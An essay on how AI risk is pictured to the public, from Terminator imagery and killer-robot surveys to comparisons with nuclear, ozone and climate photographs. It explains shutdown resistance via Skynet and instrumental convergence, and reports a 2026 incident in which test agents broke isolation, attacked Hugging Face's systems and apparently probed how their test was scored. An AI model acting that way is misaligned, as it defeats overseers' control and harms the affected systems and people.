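Nearly half of the respondents to Cave and colleagues' survey were concerned about computers overtaking people, in a question that mentioned neither robots nor weapons. The survey used only words, so it can't show whether pictures had caused the concern, but two of its results suggest that films and newspapers contributed less to it than critics assume. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People with less education and income were also less likely to have heard that computers might overtake us (39 per cent compared with 47 per cent). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator beside harmless stories about AI. Education and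 income are only a rough guide to who sees those pictures, though, since plenty of people in that group don't read tabloids.

Critics can cite the 25 per cent of respondents who mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues suggest that imagining AI with a body might lead people to worry about "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook biased software. This is the complaint that people fear the wrong thing, but the researchers offered it only as a possibility. They didn't ask respondents about biased software, or check whether those who described robots feared different things from those who described computers.

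Another survey, commissioned by the Royal Society, found that British people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in systems for predicting crime or diagnosing disease. Rodriguez (2017) reported this in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, under a photograph of a robot. The ranking could be sensible, because a faulty car can kill its passenger today, while most people expect never to encounter a crime prediction system. It therefore may not show that people fear machines with bodies and ignore software.

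More recent British surveys don't suggest that people are thinking mainly of film robots. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people commonly used the words "scary", "worry" and "unsure" to describe their feelings about AI. A third of the public used chatbots at least monthly, and pessimism grew as people became more familiar with AI. Euronews (2026) reported a King's College London survey in which the public again felt more fear than excitement. The main worry was jobs, especially for young people starting work, and people don't get that worry from pictures of the Terminator.

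### Killer robots by name

The closest thing to a test of the Terminator's influence concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. In a passage quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, asked whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films.

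Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the label "killer robots" changes people's opinions of autonomous weapons. She described the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. In a YouGov survey, she asked 1,000 Americans about machines that choose their own targets, with half randomly assigned to read "autonomous weapons" and half "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, with nearly 40 per cent of everyone surveyed strongly opposed, and the wording made almost no difference.

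A reader of the blog objected that a comic-book phrase might do harm by making a serious issue easy to mock, rather than by frightening people. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to see which effect would appear, and had found little of either. Her survey is about the only evidence on whether Terminator language makes a danger seem silly, and it isn't precise. With 500 people in each group and opinion divided roughly in half, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 percentage points, so the label could have raised or lowered support for the campaign by several points without her noticing.

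Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran a larger study, published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on those views overall.

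People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition only among the most committed fans. The link between films and opinions is weaker evidence than the rest, because nobody assigned people to watch science fiction for years, and fans may have thought more about machines that kill. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

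Their summary refers to the effects of "killer robot images", but they showed participants no pictures and instead varied a label and the order of the questions. Their result still counts against the idea that the public dislikes autonomous weapons because of Hollywood. It is less informative about AI in general, since autonomous weapons are machines that kill people, and a Terminator is a fairly apt illustration of one.

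### Whether doom crowds out present harms

Critics often say stories of AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Researchers have tested this version of the complaint about fearing the wrong thing more thoroughly than any other, though again with words rather than pictures.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that no group's headlines would be more sensational than another's.

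People who read about existential threats thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they also thought AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they judged that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the third, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

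People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. The study's results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about discrimination.

The experiments don't refute two parts of the critics' case. First, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, points out that individual readers are only part of the question. Talk of extinction could still affect what governments fund, or which experts they listen to, without changing any reader's mind. Second, the review says that researchers have not yet established how much human-like portrayals contribute. The headlines in the experiments may have made people fear a catastrophe without giving them any particular picture of it, and a robot beside the same headlines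 might have given them one.

In 2025, SciTechDaily reprinted the University of Zurich's announcement of these results as *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*. The picture at the top was labelled "Evil Artificial Intelligence Robot", but the article described how people worry more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about doomsday.

Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a similar distraction among American defence officials. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the country should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds argues that such talk draws attention away from duller uses of AI that already affect who gets killed, such as software that sorts data to help choose targets. He also argues that it can encourage an arms race, because no country wants to lack weapons that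 its rivals have. His evidence comes from officials' speeches and testimony, and he did not test what they believed. But his examples suggest that frightening pictures of AI may not make people more cautious about building it.

### The case for the Terminator

Some people who worry about AI think the comparison to the Terminator films is fair. One is skluug, a pseudonymous writer who claimed no expertise and who defended it in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. skluug argued that someone who asks whether AI could end up like the films is asking whether machines might wipe us out, not about time travel. Researchers who fear a catastrophe think machines might, so in skluug's view they misinform the person who asked if they reply that the real danger is nothing like the films.

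On this view, the films and the researchers start from the same two ideas, that machines could come to outmatch us and that they might want something we don't. Experts deny the resemblance mainly to avoid sounding mad, skluug suspects, but the denial backfires. Listeners hear that the danger is unlike the film, then hear about machines killing everyone, and wonder what the expert is hiding.

Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensational and may mislead, but thinks the public needs evocative stories as a way into a difficult technical debate. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits films about asteroids with some of the political support for watching the skies. This example gives the argument limited support, because the films came out soon after astronomers saw a comet strike Jupiter. Ord was also not optimistic about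 repeating the success with other catastrophes.

Whether the likeness holds depends on which part of the films one compares.

On loss of control, the Terminator films closely match what researchers describe. In the second film, the American military hands its defences to Skynet, a computer network, which learns so quickly that its alarmed operators try to switch it off. Skynet then attacks them. Researchers argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They call this instrumental convergence, since very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

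The journalist Kelsey Piper objected on a podcast in 2021 that the Terminator films show robots that loathe humanity, whereas researchers fear indifference. As skluug points out, this objection gets the plot wrong. Skynet attacks because it considers people a threat, and the robots that hate people come from other stories, such as *The Matrix*. But a still of a metal skull with red eyes doesn't show the operators trying to switch Skynet off, so anyone who hasn't seen the film lately will see a machine that looks as though it hates them.

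Skynet is software and the robots are its weapons, so a picture of the Terminator shows the weapon but not the system that sent it. Software could do harm without a body, by breaking into computers, moving money or deceiving people. AI might also use armed machines, though. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described AI systems that seek influence, and explained that he meant this to include control of the military.

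The war in the films needs a human resistance with some chance of winning. skluug concedes that a far more intelligent opponent might not leave such a resistance, which would make the real danger worse than the fictional one. The real danger might also look nothing like a war. Christiano described two routes to catastrophe and said the second was more like *Terminator*.

The films therefore get the reason for the danger roughly right and its appearance mostly wrong. Campaigners can explain the reason by retelling the plot, but picture editors can show only the appearance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI escaping control, could reasonably believe in something like Skynet and still be annoyed, as he told an interviewer in 2018, that journalists kept illustrating it with the robot.

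### What has aged

Much of this criticism dates from when AI systems mostly answered questions or sorted data. Companies now sell AI agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, running programs, sending messages and changing files.

The objection that the pictures show AI acting by itself has therefore weakened. In 2019, Cave and colleagues could treat "robots" as a poor description of AI partly because robots act in the physical world, and AI doesn't have to. It was an exaggeration then to describe AI as a machine that acts by itself. That description now fits existing products, although it might still be wrong to imagine them with robot bodies.

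The division between present and speculative harms has weakened too. Hoes and Gilardi sorted their headlines that way, and Reynolds warned against attending to future machines at the expense of existing ones. An agent that deletes a company's records without permission does harm today, and is also a small instance of what people mean by losing control. Such incidents don't make a catastrophe likely, since a system can ignore an instruction without wanting to survive, let alone having the means to defeat an army. But "that's science fiction" is no longer a sufficient answer to someone who asks whether AI could act against its owners' wishes.

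The evidence about the public, like the criticism, is now dated. Cave and colleagues surveyed people before most of them had used a chatbot, and probably fewer than a quarter of Britons would now think first of the word "robot". Young and Carpenter's respondents also had far less direct experience of AI than people do now, so they may have relied more on films for their idea of it.

The objection that AI doesn't have a humanoid body has held up best. An agent runs in a data centre that its user never sees, so a humanoid robot is as bad a likeness of it as of older systems. The mistake may matter even more now, because a person who expects dangerous AI to look like a robot could give an agent her passwords without thinking of it as the same kind of thing. Nobody has tested whether robot pictures have this effect. An experimenter could do so by showing people identical stories with different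 pictures, then asking what access they would grant an agent.

The complaint that pictures of a lone robot hide the people responsible still applies to AI agents, because someone decides which files an agent can open without asking.

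## Why advanced AI risk has so few photographs

Climate campaigners once had much the same problem as people who worry about advanced AI. In the early 1990s they were warning about harm that mostly lay in the future, so they could not yet photograph most of it. Doyle (2007), in *Picturing the Clima(c)tic*, studied how the environmental group Greenpeace dealt with this. Greenpeace had always used photographs as proof, but a photograph can prove only what has already happened. Doyle argued that by the time anyone could photograph climate change, it was too late to prevent it.

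### How Greenpeace got its photographs

Greenpeace published its first public campaign report on climate change, *Climate Time Bomb*, in 1994. The sun on its cover reminded Doyle of an atomic bomb's mushroom cloud. Inside, each of 12 likely effects had its own page, half photograph and half text. Readers could learn little from the photographs of a wave, an insect and an empty beach. Those of a flooded road and a house wrecked by a hurricane were clearer, but they showed bad weather, so the text had to connect them with climate change by listing records, such as the eight hottest years up to then, all since 1980.

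In 1997 another report relied on a red globe and a graph of temperatures from 1860 to 2090, about two-fifths of it forecast. The same year, people on the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* photographed a huge crack in Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf, with a small human figure beside it for scale. That picture dominated the cover of a 1998 report. The news media made heavy use of another Greenpeace photograph, of a walrus on a melting piece of ice.

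Doyle thinks this evidence freed Greenpeace to talk more about solutions such as wind power. By 2001 the group could campaign against the oil company Esso with no pictures of climate damage, only its logo and images of President George W. Bush. *Seeing the Climate?*, a companion chapter, argues that the lack of visual evidence had held back the earlier campaigns.

Greenpeace UK had no organised archive, so Doyle pieced this history together from printed reports, interviews with staff and her own years as a volunteer. These sources can't show how readers responded. Her conclusion about lateness is also too strong for climate change, and would fit a danger that struck all at once much better. Warming builds up over decades, so the cracked ice of 1997 was early damage, and cutting emissions could still prevent worse.

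### The mushroom cloud and the ozone map

People who warned about nuclear weapons had a picture from the start. Hales, in *The Atomic Sublime*, calls the mushroom cloud the central icon of atomic culture, and *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future* describes how the cloud over Nagasaki came to stand for an age of nuclear anxiety. People in that age feared a war between nuclear-armed countries, which never came. They could picture it because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and because governments kept filming new explosions in deserts and on Pacific islands.

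Photographs of these tests avoid Doyle's problem. Each one records a real event, at a site chosen for it, and viewers could use it to imagine the same thing happening to their own town.

The mushroom cloud wasn't a warning by itself, though. Clark County in Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, put one on its official seal, according to the Nuclear Museum. When the artist Robert Osborn drew the cloud as a protest, within months of the end of the war, he had to give it a smirking skull for a face. Pictures of the cloud also leave out the people it harmed, much as the polar bear pictures left out the Inuit. Curationist's *Art of the Atomic Bomb* discusses a test photograph, now in the Metropolitan Museum in New York, alongside the high rates of thyroid cancer among Marshall Islanders since the tests.

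In May 1985 three British scientists published a graph of the average ozone above Halley Bay, their research station in Antarctica, for every October since 1957. It showed a steep fall in the ozone layer, a region of gas high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) found that the team had worked hard on the design. They shortened the axis for the years after an early draft, which made the fall look steeper. Joseph Farman, the lead author, thought that even a lay reader would see what was going on, but few news outlets took notice.

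Grevsmühl attributes this partly to the graph, which could show only what the British had measured on the ground. NASA scientists used satellite measurements of ozone across the whole southern hemisphere to make maps with a hole in the middle, over Antarctica. The *New York Times* printed one in November 1985. Less than two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible.

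It is hard to say how much the map contributed. American negotiators had kept the Antarctic findings out of the formal talks because nobody could yet explain them, but a delegate remembered a NASA scientist showing pictures of the hole anyway. The United States had already banned some uses of the chemicals, and industry had begun to develop substitutes. Still, *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* treats the ozone hole as a threat that won some public understanding and concern when climate change had not.

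The ozone hole is also the clearest counterexample to Doyle's view that once harm is visible, it is too late. Scientists mapped the damage after it had begun, and governments then acted. NASA's *Antarctic Ozone Hole Maximum Area, 1979-2025* reports model projections that the hole will return to its pre-1980 size by about 2075.

### What these pictures had in common

Each of these pictures seems to have been possible because something had happened, a camera or satellite could record it, people could explain the cause in a sentence, and the harm affected something they already cared about. This comparison is ours, not the historians'.

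| | What had happened | What a camera or satellite could record | The cause in a sentence | What people cared about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Two bombings and many tests | A vast cloud | A bomb explodes | Their own cities |
| Ozone loss | Ozone thinned over Antarctica each spring | A hole on a map | Gases from spray cans and air conditioners destroy ozone | Skin cancer |
| Climate change | Ice melted and broke up | Cracks, floes, stranded animals | Burning fuel warms the planet | Wild animals and places |
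| Advanced AI risk | Tests and minor incidents, no catastrophe | Buildings, screens, people | Disputed | Their lives, children and jobs |

Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when we chose them because they had famous pictures. Other dangers may have met all four conditions without producing a famous picture. The conditions also don't seem equally important. The walrus picture spread even though it didn't show what had melted the ice, because a caption could supply the cause.

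Advanced AI risk has few photographs mainly because there has been no catastrophe to photograph. In a typical account of one, a company builds a very capable system, the system pursues something its makers didn't intend, it gains control of computers, money or weapons, and people can't stop it. A photograph of the first step would show an office. Some researchers reject one or more of these steps.

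People could stage an event instead of waiting for one, as they did with nuclear tests, but tests of AI systems produce text rather than a cloud to photograph. Companies and government institutes run these tests to see whether the systems will break rules or help with attacks. A photographer could take a picture of the screen, but viewers would have to read the passage, understand it, and trust whoever chose it.

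### Charts in place of photographs

Where there is something to measure but little to see, a chart can sometimes take the place of a photograph. The Keeling curve, for example, shows carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii rising from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to almost 410 in 2017. Grevsmühl thinks it is persuasive because scientists measured the gas in one place, almost without a break. But a chart can take time to become famous. *Multiplicity and the making of "simple and unambiguous"*, a paper for a 2026 history of science conference, disputes the claim, often made by historians, that the curve alerted people to global warming from about 1960, and examines how it became an icon.

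The "hockey stick", a graph by the climate scientist Michael Mann, drew more criticism. It shows several centuries of fairly steady temperatures, like the stick's handle, and then a sharp rise. Thermometer records go back only to the mid-19th century, so Mann had to estimate earlier temperatures from indirect evidence such as tree rings. Critics focused on how he combined these sources and how uncertain the estimates were.

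The warming stripes, designed by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, are simpler. Each year is a coloured band, blue if cool and red if warm. Bravo and colleagues report that graphics like this entered popular culture in the 2010s. An experiment on a different kind of climate graphic suggests one reason they caught on.

Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. They also perceived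 a larger change in temperature, although only the other group had seen the temperatures.

The 0.9-point gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than most effects in the experiments with photographs. But an opinion about an invented town is probably easier to shift than one about climate change in general, and the researchers asked people about impact, not what they would do. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 440 people, when they added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used real records. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

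A further experiment with 398 people suggested why the lake graph worked. Asked whether the data contained a sudden change, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake graph said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw a temperature graph. Neither contained one, because the researchers had generated all the data with a steady trend. They then wrote a program that judged how likely a sudden shift was in each year:

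P(shift in year i, given the data) ∝ P(the data, given a shift in year i) × P(shift in year i)

A shift is more believable the better it explains the years before and after it. On a temperature graph, a few mild winters can look like ordinary variation. But a lake that used to freeze nearly every year and now hardly ever does looks as if something happened in between. The program mistakenly detected a shift, as the people did.

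So the lake graph raises concern partly by making people see a jump that never happened. The researchers present the method as compatible with scientific accuracy, and every point on such a graph can be true. But a campaigner who uses one knowing that it misleads people in this way is acting somewhat like the editors who captioned the starving bear.

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, says in NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy* that the finding helps explain the appeal of the stripes, which turn continuous data into something closer to a yes or no. The stripes have many shades, so his explanation is a plausible extension of the finding rather than a result. NASA's ozone maps may be another example, because they show a gradual thinning as a hole with a definite edge. The hole is the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, the standard measure, and it still contains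 ozone.

The nearest thing AI has to the Keeling curve is a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, or about six doublings in 29 months.

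How alarming the chart looks depends on its vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the points form a fairly straight line. On an ordinary axis, the early systems lie flat along the bottom and the latest rise steeply. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. A straight line may therefore mislead readers who don't notice that the axis is logarithmic.

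The chart has some of the hockey stick's weaknesses. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut its figures for recent systems by up to 20 per cent, and in May it said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. Unlike the hockey stick, which is least certain about the distant past, METR's chart is least certain about the most capable systems, which worry people most.

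METR also does the opposite of the lake graph. It records whether each attempt at a task succeeds or fails, then turns those yes-or-no results into a smooth curve. A designer could instead draw a grid of familiar jobs and fill in each square once an AI system had done that job. If Liu and colleagues are right, the grid would look more dramatic than the curve, and it might make progress seem more sudden than it was. Nobody appears to have tested such a grid.

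The main difference between METR's chart and the climate charts is that METR's measures ability, not harm, and a better design wouldn't change that. Hardly anyone is pleased to see carbon dioxide rising, but a longer task length is good news for a company that wants to automate its accounting. Like the cloud on Clark County's seal, the chart serves as a warning only when someone explains why it should.

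### Filming what hasn't happened

Another option is to invent a realistic picture. *Picturing the future-conditional* (Mahony, 2016) studies photomontages that show familiar places as climate change might leave them, often by adding scenery from far away. People who fear certain uses of AI have done something similar on film.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, made the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It opens with a cheerful executive launching a product on stage, then moves to news reports of tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists and only needs combining. Campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

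The film has nearly everything in the table: an event, something to see, a simple cause, and victims who include students. But the event is fictional. A photograph has authority because it is a trace of something real, and viewers who know the film is fiction have no reason to treat it as such a trace. Those who mistake it for news have been deceived.

Paul Scharre, who takes the dangers of autonomous weapons seriously, objected that the scenario ignored how armies and police could defend people against small drones. His objection is reasonable, and a filmmaker who has to invent the event will always face one like it. No one could raise such an objection to photographs of Nagasaki, because the bombing really happened.

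The film is also about weapons that people choose to use, and it barely deals with AI escaping human control. A film about that would have to show software running on a computer, which may be one reason filmmakers keep giving AI a body.

### Protesters, former employees and families

According to *The Climate Witness*, climate groups found that data graphics alone didn't put enough pressure on the public or lawmakers, so they added documentary pictures of the people and places affected. There are also people whose faces could represent concern about AI.

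Protesters holding signs outside AI companies' offices are easy to photograph, and the pictures are easy to understand, but they show only that somebody is worried. The discussion groups in London and Berlin mostly disliked pictures of protesters, except for one who was plainly in danger. An AI protester in San Francisco can't claim to be in more danger than anyone else there.

Employees who leave AI companies and speak out know what the systems can do, and some have given up a lot of money to say so. But their testimony is in the article, and the portrait beside it shows a person in a chair, much like the portraits of politicians that fill climate coverage.

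In AI, the closest equivalents to climate victims are the families who blame a chatbot for a death. Adam Raine was a teenager whose death by suicide led to a lawsuit and extensive coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they jumped as stories like his appeared. In their focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Raine and another teenager, Sewell Setzer. The researchers think these stories work because any parent can imagine losing a child, and because one vivid case makes such deaths seem more common.

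The stories had names, a lawsuit and an accused company as well as photographs, so, as with Rokia, nobody can tell how much the photographs contributed.

These deaths are a harm that chatbots may already be causing their users. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about such cases will create demand for laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That could happen if the laws make companies test their systems and take responsibility for them. But legislators could respond with age checks and helplines, which would protect teenagers and do nothing about an AI system that escaped control. Voters might be content with that, much as some people cared about the polar bear but not about global warming.

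### An incident with nothing to photograph

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This was a real event that bore directly on whether people can control AI systems. It met the condition that seemed hardest to meet, but there was still almost nothing to photograph. Anyone who visited either company that week would have found people at desks. An editor who wanted a picture could choose a logo, a portrait of an executive, a screenshot, a data centre or an illustration of a robot. A reader could not tell from any of these whether the story was about this event or the company's profits.

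The record of the incident is mostly text. A page of messages between the agents could be the nearest thing to a photograph of what happened, since it is also a direct trace. But people can't take in a page of text at a glance, and most readers couldn't judge whether a few messages were typical of the 70,000.

The first famous photograph of an AI accident may therefore show a crashed self-driving car or delivery robot rather than the risks of advanced AI, because those crashes happen in the street, where people have phones. A dented robot could come to stand for AI risk because it was outdoors where people could photograph it, just as beaches became the usual picture of heatwaves.

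### Whether the missing pictures hold concern down

Polls suggest that people can worry about AI without photographs of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which ran one of these polls, surveying about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. In that survey, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, so a danger that nobody has photographed worried about as many people as dangers they can see around them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in 2025, 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and the King's College London survey reported in 2026 found more fear than excitement in Britain.

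It takes no effort, though, to tell a pollster that something concerns you. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI is less salient to people than the other things they have to think about.

Climate change and mental health both ranked above AI. The polar bear could help explain climate change's ranking, but mental health has no picture nearly as famous. People know about mental health from their families and their own lives. Climate change has also had several more decades of news coverage, school lessons and elections than AI.

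Trippenbach and colleagues have a different explanation for why talk of extinction hasn't moved people to act. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own experience. To find out what does move people, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

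Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. The researchers openly want to mobilise the public, and they advise campaigning on jobs and children.

Like the grid sorting in the climate picture studies, this method can only rank items against each other, so it can't show whether any of the 18 messages made people more willing to act. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

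The rest of the ranking doesn't fit the three explanations very well. Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both are about death on a large scale. Messages about inequality did badly, although inequality is all around us.

None of the messages in the survey had a picture, so it can't show what a photograph would have added. The best evidence that pictures matter is in a footnote, where Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion. Viewers had never experienced nuclear war either, but the researchers argue that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a film about AI catastrophe can't rely on real photographs the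 way a film about nuclear war could.

This suggests that the lack of pictures may help keep AI low on people's lists of problems, but it hasn't stopped people from being concerned. The experiments with climate photographs give little reason to expect one new picture to change AI's ranking or people's concern.

### Whether there is anything to photograph

People who doubt that AI threatens humanity can explain the missing photographs more simply, by saying there is no such threat to photograph. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that experts and the public tend to think a catastrophe unlikely. In the doubters' view, campaigners who ask for better pictures are treating a lack of evidence as a communication problem, and a powerful picture would only make people surer of something nobody has shown to be true.

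The missing photograph is very weak evidence either way. If AI could cause a catastrophe but hasn't yet, there would be no photograph of one. If it never could, there would be no photograph either. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these two chances:

P(no photograph, if the danger is real) ÷ P(no photograph, if it isn't) ≈ 1

A ratio of 1 should leave a person's opinion unchanged. Warning signs are better evidence, because we should expect more small failures of control if AI can escape control than if it can't. The July break-in is some evidence that it can, but weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests, because METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

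The sceptic has a stronger case about measurements. When Greenpeace had no good photographs, it had temperature records and a United Nations panel of scientists who had concluded that people were adding greenhouse gases to the air. The graph of October ozone came before the map. Climate and ozone campaigners wanted to illustrate a harm that scientists could already measure. METR's chart measures something that might lead to harm. The case for expecting that harm depends on reasoning about systems nobody has built yet, and a photograph couldn't supply the missing measurements.

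Governments have sometimes acted before the evidence was complete. When they signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists hadn't yet agreed on what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Negotiators treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution, partly because waiting could have been harmful. Whether AI calls for the same response depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and on the drawbacks of caution, none of which anyone can learn from a photograph.

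Whether photographs would come in time also depends on how quickly the harm would come. If AI systems cause worse and worse accidents over many years, photographs will accumulate, as they did for climate change, and people will have time to respond. If the worst outcome arrives suddenly, Doyle's remark about photographs coming too late would be right about AI, though it was too gloomy about melting ice.
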